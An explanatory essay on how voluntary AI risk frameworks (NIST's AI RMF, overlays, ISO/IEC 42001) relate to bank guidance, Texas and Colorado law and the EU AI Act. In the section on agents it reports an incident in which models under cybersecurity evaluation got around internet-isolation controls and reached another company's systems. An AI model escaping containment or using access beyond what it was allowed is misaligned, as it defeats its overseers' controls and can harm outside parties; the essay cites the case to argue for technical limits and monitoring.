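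NIST recommended in the AI RMF that organizations manage AI risk together with their other risks, and the Profile applies this advice to generative AI. Under MP-4.1-003, a company should connect its new policies to its existing governance of models, data, software and IT. NIST also says companies can apply "standard or existing risk controls and processes" to generative AI from other firms, which contradicts part of the June 17 argument.

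NIST has since started adapting its security catalog, SP 800-53, to AI by writing "overlays", which NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines as fully specified sets of security controls tailored from a standard baseline. NIST intends companies to use them with their existing cybersecurity programs. The project's web page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* (2025), uses the term "super intelligence" because a September 2026 executive order told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with it. NIST proposes five overlays, covering generative assistants, predictive AI, single agents, multiple agents and AI developers. By October 2026 it had posted only the concept paper and an outline of the predictive AI overlay. A related draft, NIST's *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025), also follows the structure of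 an existing cybersecurity framework.

NIST calls the subjects of the overlays "use cases", although they are much broader than an insurer's chatbot. So NIST is following something like Shattuck's principle, but it is also adapting the kind of process that she and her colleagues said could not be adapted.

The best reply on their behalf is that security is the wrong test. The overlays protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. A chatbot could invent flood coverage without leaking data, corrupting records or going offline, so a security team could approve it in good faith.

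Bank regulators' treatment of generative AI further supports Shattuck and colleagues. In April 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation revised their guidance on model risk but left out generative and agentic AI, at least for now, as "novel and rapidly evolving" (OCC, *Model Risk Management*, 2026). The regulators did cover vendors' models and recognize that a practice suited to one purpose may not suit another. Model-risk management can therefore handle two of the problems that Shattuck and colleagues thought were beyond it.

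Regulators also did not tell banks to set up a separate process. *SR 26-2 lands*, a blog post by the vendor Roval AI, quotes a footnote saying that a bank's own "risk management and governance practices" should guide the controls for anything the guidance omits.

The flat "no" is too strong. Companies need new tests and new expertise for generative AI, but an insurer's existing product committee could decide on the chatbot if someone brought it the results of the 300 questions. Credo AI's own researchers later took a similar position in *The Unified Control Framework* (Eisenberg, Gamboa and Sherman, 2025), writing that AI governance "should integrate with existing enterprise processes rather than reinvent them". They called the balance between existing practices and AI-specific controls an open challenge. They also thanked Shattuck, among others, for feedback.

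### Is a longer list of controls better?

Shattuck and Stewart wrote that a larger index lets Credo AI's software recommend controls more quickly and accurately, but they gave no test results. The accuracy claim is plausible, since an entry about false statements on insurance coverage would help the insurer more than one about misinformation in general. But a long list is likely to contain many overlapping entries that staff have to work through.

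Eisenberg and colleagues worked in the opposite direction. They started with over 100 controls, at least one for each of 50 risk scenarios, and merged those that overlapped, which left 41. When they compared this set with Colorado's 2024 AI law, they found no control for disclosing discrimination by an AI system, so they added a general one for responding to incidents, bringing the total to 42. The 41 merged controls each addressed 4.1 scenarios on average, and one of them, a program of adversarial testing in which people try to make a system fail, addressed eight.

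The short list leaves out some of the work because its controls are abstract. For each use case, a company must "configure" a control by choosing specific tasks that an auditor can check. The insurer's 300 questions would be one such task. Size is therefore a poor measure of a control library, because one with 700 entries and one with 42 could involve similar amounts of work described at different levels of detail.

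The evidence for the smaller set is limited too. Its authors relied mainly on interviews with colleagues and used language models to draft the guidance for each control. They acknowledge that they did not assess how much any control reduces risk. But they have the better case on efficiency, because a company gains nothing by recording the same test result under several names when it can count one test toward several risks and laws.

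### What changes with agents

A chatbot answers questions, while an AI agent can take actions and choose its own steps toward a goal. Suppose the insurer replaces its chatbot with an agent that settles small claims. Besides that purpose, the insurer would have to specify in the use case whether the agent may read medical records, email a builder or send money. It would also have to include a limit on each payment and a person who can stop the agent.

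Even a detailed description cannot keep an agent within its approved use. In a September 22, 2026 post about a new standard for agents, Credo AI recounted an incident that OpenAI had disclosed. During internal cybersecurity evaluations, OpenAI's models got around controls meant to isolate them from the internet and reached systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. A register could have correctly recorded the use case as a test, but that would not have contained the models. Containing an agent requires technical limits on what it can reach and monitoring of what it does. Credo AI now advertises a registry of agents as well as its registry of use cases, models and vendors.

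Agents can also cause harm together even when each has passed its own review. Gamboa and colleagues described an early version of this problem in 2023, in which a hiring algorithm seems unbiased in isolation but learns from performance reviews that penalize certain groups. The insurer's claims agent might similarly accept a false damage estimate from a repair company's agent, and neither company's review would have covered the exchange. NIST's proposed overlay for multiple agents may eventually help with the security side, but NIST had not published a draft as of October 2026.

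## How do voluntary US frameworks relate to binding law?

A company can choose some of the requirements for its AI system, such as the error rate an insurer sets for its chatbot, but not all of them. In the November 10, 2022 post, Shattuck wrote that a system's goals depend partly on "soft laws" (such as cultural expectations and the developers' values), published standards and "hard" laws. She considers the system's role in some larger process the most important influence.

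### A bank's credit model

Shattuck gives the example of a US bank that builds a model to predict which applicants will repay a loan. The bank wants the model to be accurate because bad loans cost it money. US law also forbids the bank to discriminate on attributes such as race and gender, and requires it to be able to tell rejected applicants why it refused them. If the bank can't get usable reasons for a refusal from the most accurate model, it has to pick another one.

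Govern 1.1 and Map 1.1 of the AI RMF would prompt the bank to document these laws but do not list them, so the bank would still need someone who knows lending law.

By June 2024, Shattuck and colleagues wanted the use case to determine the requirements for models and data, "based on laws, regulations, and standards". They named three laws that a company's existing compliance processes would not cover:

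- The EU AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk.
- New York City's Local Law 144 covers automated tools for hiring and promotion. An employer that uses one needs a yearly bias audit by an independent auditor and has to publish a summary. The audit compares selection rates between groups, much like the ratio of 0.82 in the hiring example, but the city sets no pass mark.
- Colorado's SB 21-169 restricts how insurers use outside consumer data, algorithms and predictive models.

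They did not mention Colorado's broader AI law, which the governor had signed a month earlier and which gave the AI RMF a formal legal role. None of the posts with Shattuck's name on them explains what legal weight the framework has. The November 2023 post comes closest. In it, Gamboa and colleagues wrote that the right guidelines and frameworks can help a company "reduce regulatory exposure", but they did not say which framework or law they meant.

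### Safe harbors in Texas and Colorado

The most direct way to give a voluntary framework legal force is a safe harbor, a provision that protects an organization from liability if it follows a named standard. The Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), in force since January 1, 2026, includes a safe harbor that is narrower than it first looks.

A defendant escapes liability under the Texas law if it discovers its own violation through feedback, testing, following state agencies' guidelines, or an internal review. Only the internal review route also requires the company to "substantially" comply with the most recent version of NIST's GenAI Profile or another recognized framework for AI risk. The clause therefore doesn't protect a company that follows the Profile but never finds the violation. The law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon describes the clause as protection for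 "self-discovery" in *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill*.

Suppose an online lender that is not a bank reviews its credit model and finds that an employee deliberately tuned it to reject applicants of one religion. The lender could use the Texas defense if its program met the standard. Without the defense, it could owe $80,000 to $200,000 for each violation that a court considers incurable. If the review instead finds an accidental gap between groups, the lender may not need the defense, because the Texas ban covers only intentional discrimination and unequal results alone do not prove intent. The lender could still be liable under federal law, where the Texas defense does not apply.

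Shattuck's bank would have even less use for it, because Texas treats a federally insured bank as complying with the section on discrimination if it follows all federal and state banking laws.

Colorado's 2024 law offered more. Companies had to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination by high-risk AI systems, and there were two ways in which a framework could help:

- A company that used a high-risk system could earn a legal presumption that it had taken reasonable care. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) notes that a program consistent with the AI RMF could demonstrate such care. However, the official summary, Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), lists a risk management program as only one of eight conditions. The others include an impact assessment, a yearly review and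 a chance for people to appeal.
- A company that found and corrected a violation could also defend itself by showing that it otherwise complied with a recognized framework. The insurance publisher IRMI quotes the wording, which names the "latest version" of the AI RMF together with the international standard ISO/IEC 42001.

No company ever used either route. Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) explains that Colorado replaced the law on May 14, 2026, before it took effect, and removed the duty of care. The law therefore no longer requires reasonable care, which companies could have used an AI RMF program to demonstrate.

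The new law still covers decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing, and still gives people notice and human review. It concentrates on those two protections, along with transparency and recordkeeping, according to Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) discusses the possibility that a lawsuit by the AI company x.AI could delay it.

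### Contracts, supervisors and courts

A framework can also become binding through a contract. A government that buys AI can require the seller to follow the AI RMF, and the seller is then obliged to do so even though NIST doesn't require it. The city with the road-repair tool, described at the Carnegie Mellon workshop, could have made access to the developers' code a condition of purchase. To work, such a contract has to name the documents and tests the buyer expects, because a clause that only said "follow the AI RMF" would let the seller choose which subcategories to apply.

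In late 2026, the OCC (2026) gave its bank examiners a framework of 16 components for reviewing AI, including its use in credit decisions. It is mainly for generative AI and agents, since separate model risk guidance covers conventional models like the one in Shattuck's example. The framework is not a regulation, but banks have good reason to prepare for the questions their examiners are likely to ask.

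The OCC based the strength of controls on the consequences of failure. A simple agent that can make payments may need stricter controls than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. This supports Shattuck's emphasis on the use case. But the OCC told examiners not to treat AI as a separate risk category, which counts against her claim that companies need a separate process for AI.

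A company accused of negligence could offer its AI RMF program as evidence that it took reasonable care, and a plaintiff could cite the lack of one as evidence that a company did not. Neither fact would settle the case, because US courts do not treat an industry's usual practice as conclusive. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though many other owners did without them.

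No court is known to have decided whether following the AI RMF amounts to reasonable care. Records kept under the framework could also hurt the company that keeps them. If a bank measured a large gap between groups in a model's results, filed the finding and kept using the model, a claimant could use the file to show that the bank knew about the gap.

### Why the AI RMF does not satisfy the EU AI Act

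The EU AI Act lists scoring individuals' creditworthiness as a high-risk use. If Shattuck's bank built its model for customers in the EU, the bank would have to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 9 on risk management. The table compares Article 9 with the closest single outcome in NIST's framework, Map 5.1.

| | AI RMF, Map 5.1 | EU AI Act, Article 9 |
|---|---|---|
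| Who has to act | Any organization that chooses to apply the subcategory | The provider of a high-risk system |
| What it assesses | The likelihood and size of each identified impact, good or bad | Known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including from foreseeable misuse |
| What happens next | The organization decides under Manage whether to accept the risk | The provider must reduce risks until what remains is acceptable |
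| Testing | A separate matter, under Measure | Before release, against metrics and thresholds set in advance |
| Penalty for failure | None | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

A bank that has done Map 5.1 well will have much of the analysis it needs for Article 9. It may have to add the effects of misuse, and it can no longer accept any risk it likes. Article 9's rule that thresholds must be set before testing closely matches Shattuck's alignment step.

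Article 9 does not specify the threshold, so the EU relies on "harmonized standards" for such details. European standards bodies write these at the European Commission's request. Once the EU has published a reference to a standard in its Official Journal, regulators presume that a system that follows the standard meets the legal requirements it covers (a "presumption of conformity"). Following the AI RMF does not give a company this presumption.

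Harmonized standards are voluntary too, as Credo AI notes in an article on AI governance. A provider may take another approach, but then it has to demonstrate itself that the approach complies. Credo AI expected the new standards to apply to individual products and contain clear requirements, which would make them much more prescriptive than the AI RMF.

The EU AI Act entered into force on August 1, 2024. Its bans on certain practices have applied since February 2, 2025, and its rules for general-purpose models since August 2, 2025. The requirements for listed high-risk uses, such as credit scoring, were due to apply on August 2, 2026, but the EU delayed them to December 2, 2027. The requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, apply from August 2, 2028. Monitaur, a vendor of governance software, advises insurers to use the "16-month runway" to build their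 programs.

### What an ISO certificate adds

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, falls between the AI RMF and the EU AI Act. It is voluntary, but an auditor can check whether a company meets its requirements, so the company can earn a certificate. Tech Jacks Solutions' *EU AI Act News* contrasts it with the AI RMF, which the vendor calls "voluntary but increasingly expected".

The certificate covers a company's management system: its policies, responsibilities and procedures for improving them. A certified bank has shown that it has a process for reviewing its credit models, but an individual model could still treat applicants unfairly. The certificate also does not by itself create a presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act. It is most useful to customers or business partners who want an outside check of the company's procedures.

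### A framework under revision

In its AI Action Plan of July 23, 2025, the White House told NIST to revise the AI RMF by removing references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), a slide presentation from March, repeated the instruction. In August 2026, a notice on the online edition of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) still described the new version as in progress.

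NIST has kept developing the framework. In April 2026 it released a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure. After the September order to replace the term "artificial intelligence", it renamed its main AI page *Super intelligence*. At the end of that month, the page still listed the AI Risk Management Framework under its old name.

Govern 3 is the most obvious target for the revision, because it gives priority to "workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility". The instruction does not mention Measure 2.11, on fairness and bias. Even if NIST also deleted Measure 2.11, Shattuck's bank would still need to test its credit model for discrimination, because lending law requires it. A company that derived all its requirements from the AI RMF might wrongly conclude that it could stop testing.

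The revision also creates a problem for laws that cite the framework. If a statute refers to the "latest version", as Colorado's did, a federal agency can change what counts as a defense under state law without a vote by the state legislature, which could suddenly weaken a company's defense. If a statute names a fixed version, companies know what to follow, but that version may become outdated.

The practical effect is small for now. Colorado's clause never took effect, and Texas refers to the GenAI Profile, so a new edition of the AI RMF would not automatically change the document that Texas companies must follow. Those companies can also use another recognized framework. A change of title could cause confusion because Texas cites the Profile by its full name, which includes "Artificial Intelligence". The lawyer Jennifer Dickey points out in *AI by any other name?* that the September order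 left existing legal definitions unchanged for now. A company that plans to rely on a safe harbor should record which version it followed and when.

### Should legislators require what NIST recommends?

One argument for voluntary frameworks is that they prepare companies for laws that are still being developed. Credo AI, which sells software for this purpose, invites companies to begin their "compliance journey" with the AI RMF. Shattuck argued in 2022 that hard rules were very difficult to write while few organizations had much experience governing AI, and that governance had to change along with the technology.

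Colorado's experience partly supports this. The legislature passed a detailed law in 2024, postponed it and replaced it before it took effect. A company that had built an AI RMF program in the meantime would still have its list of systems, its documents and its arrangements for human review, which should all help under the new law. But a company that did nothing for those two years faced no penalty. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* reports that the state's attorney general had also promised not to enforce the original law that summer.

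This lack of consequences is the main objection to relying on voluntary frameworks. The companies most likely to adopt one may be those that were already careful. Someone wrongly refused a loan has no say in whether the bank adopts the AI RMF, and cannot complain to NIST if the bank ignores it. A binding rule would also protect a careful lender from competitors who save money by skipping the tests. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, describes Colorado's 2024 law as the first in the nation to regulate AI in important decisions in areas such as jobs, health care and education, and notes that its replacement repealed significant parts of it.

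The objection is strong, but making the AI RMF compulsory as written would not solve the problem, because a bank can satisfy Measure 2.11 even with a terrible result. To protect borrowers, a legislature would have to specify who must act on the result, what level of risk is unacceptable and who can impose a penalty. Article 9 of the EU AI Act specifies the first and part of the second, and leaves the technical detail to standards. The delay to Europe's high-risk rules shows that this route is also slow.

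US AI policy remains unsettled. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A year later, members of Congress had made three major proposals to regulate the most capable AI models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None had become law, and none would override stronger state laws.

### Has transparency produced common standards?

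In the November 14, 2022 post, Shattuck predicted a convergence that would end in mature frameworks like those in cybersecurity, and she called transparency "the first step" toward it. Four years later, common standards are arriving, but mostly in a different way. Standards bodies wrote ISO/IEC 42001, and the European Commission requested the harmonized standards to support a law. Neither simply emerged from published test results, though companies' experience no doubt influenced both.

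The disclosures that lawmakers have required also often don't help companies judge how large a gap between groups is acceptable. A notice to a rejected borrower may help that person correct an error or appeal, but other banks can't learn from it how large a gap the lender found or would accept. New York's published hiring audits are more useful because they contain comparable ratios, but they have no pass mark, so an employer can't use them to determine how much inequality is too much.

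NIST notes in the AI RMF, reproduced in AGORA's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework*, that a transparent system is not necessarily accurate, secure or fair, but that it is hard to tell whether an opaque one is. Shattuck was therefore right that transparency has to come early, since nobody can set a sensible limit for bias in credit models without knowing what existing models do. But banks could publish their ratios for years without agreeing on a limit, so someone with the authority to set one would still have to do so.
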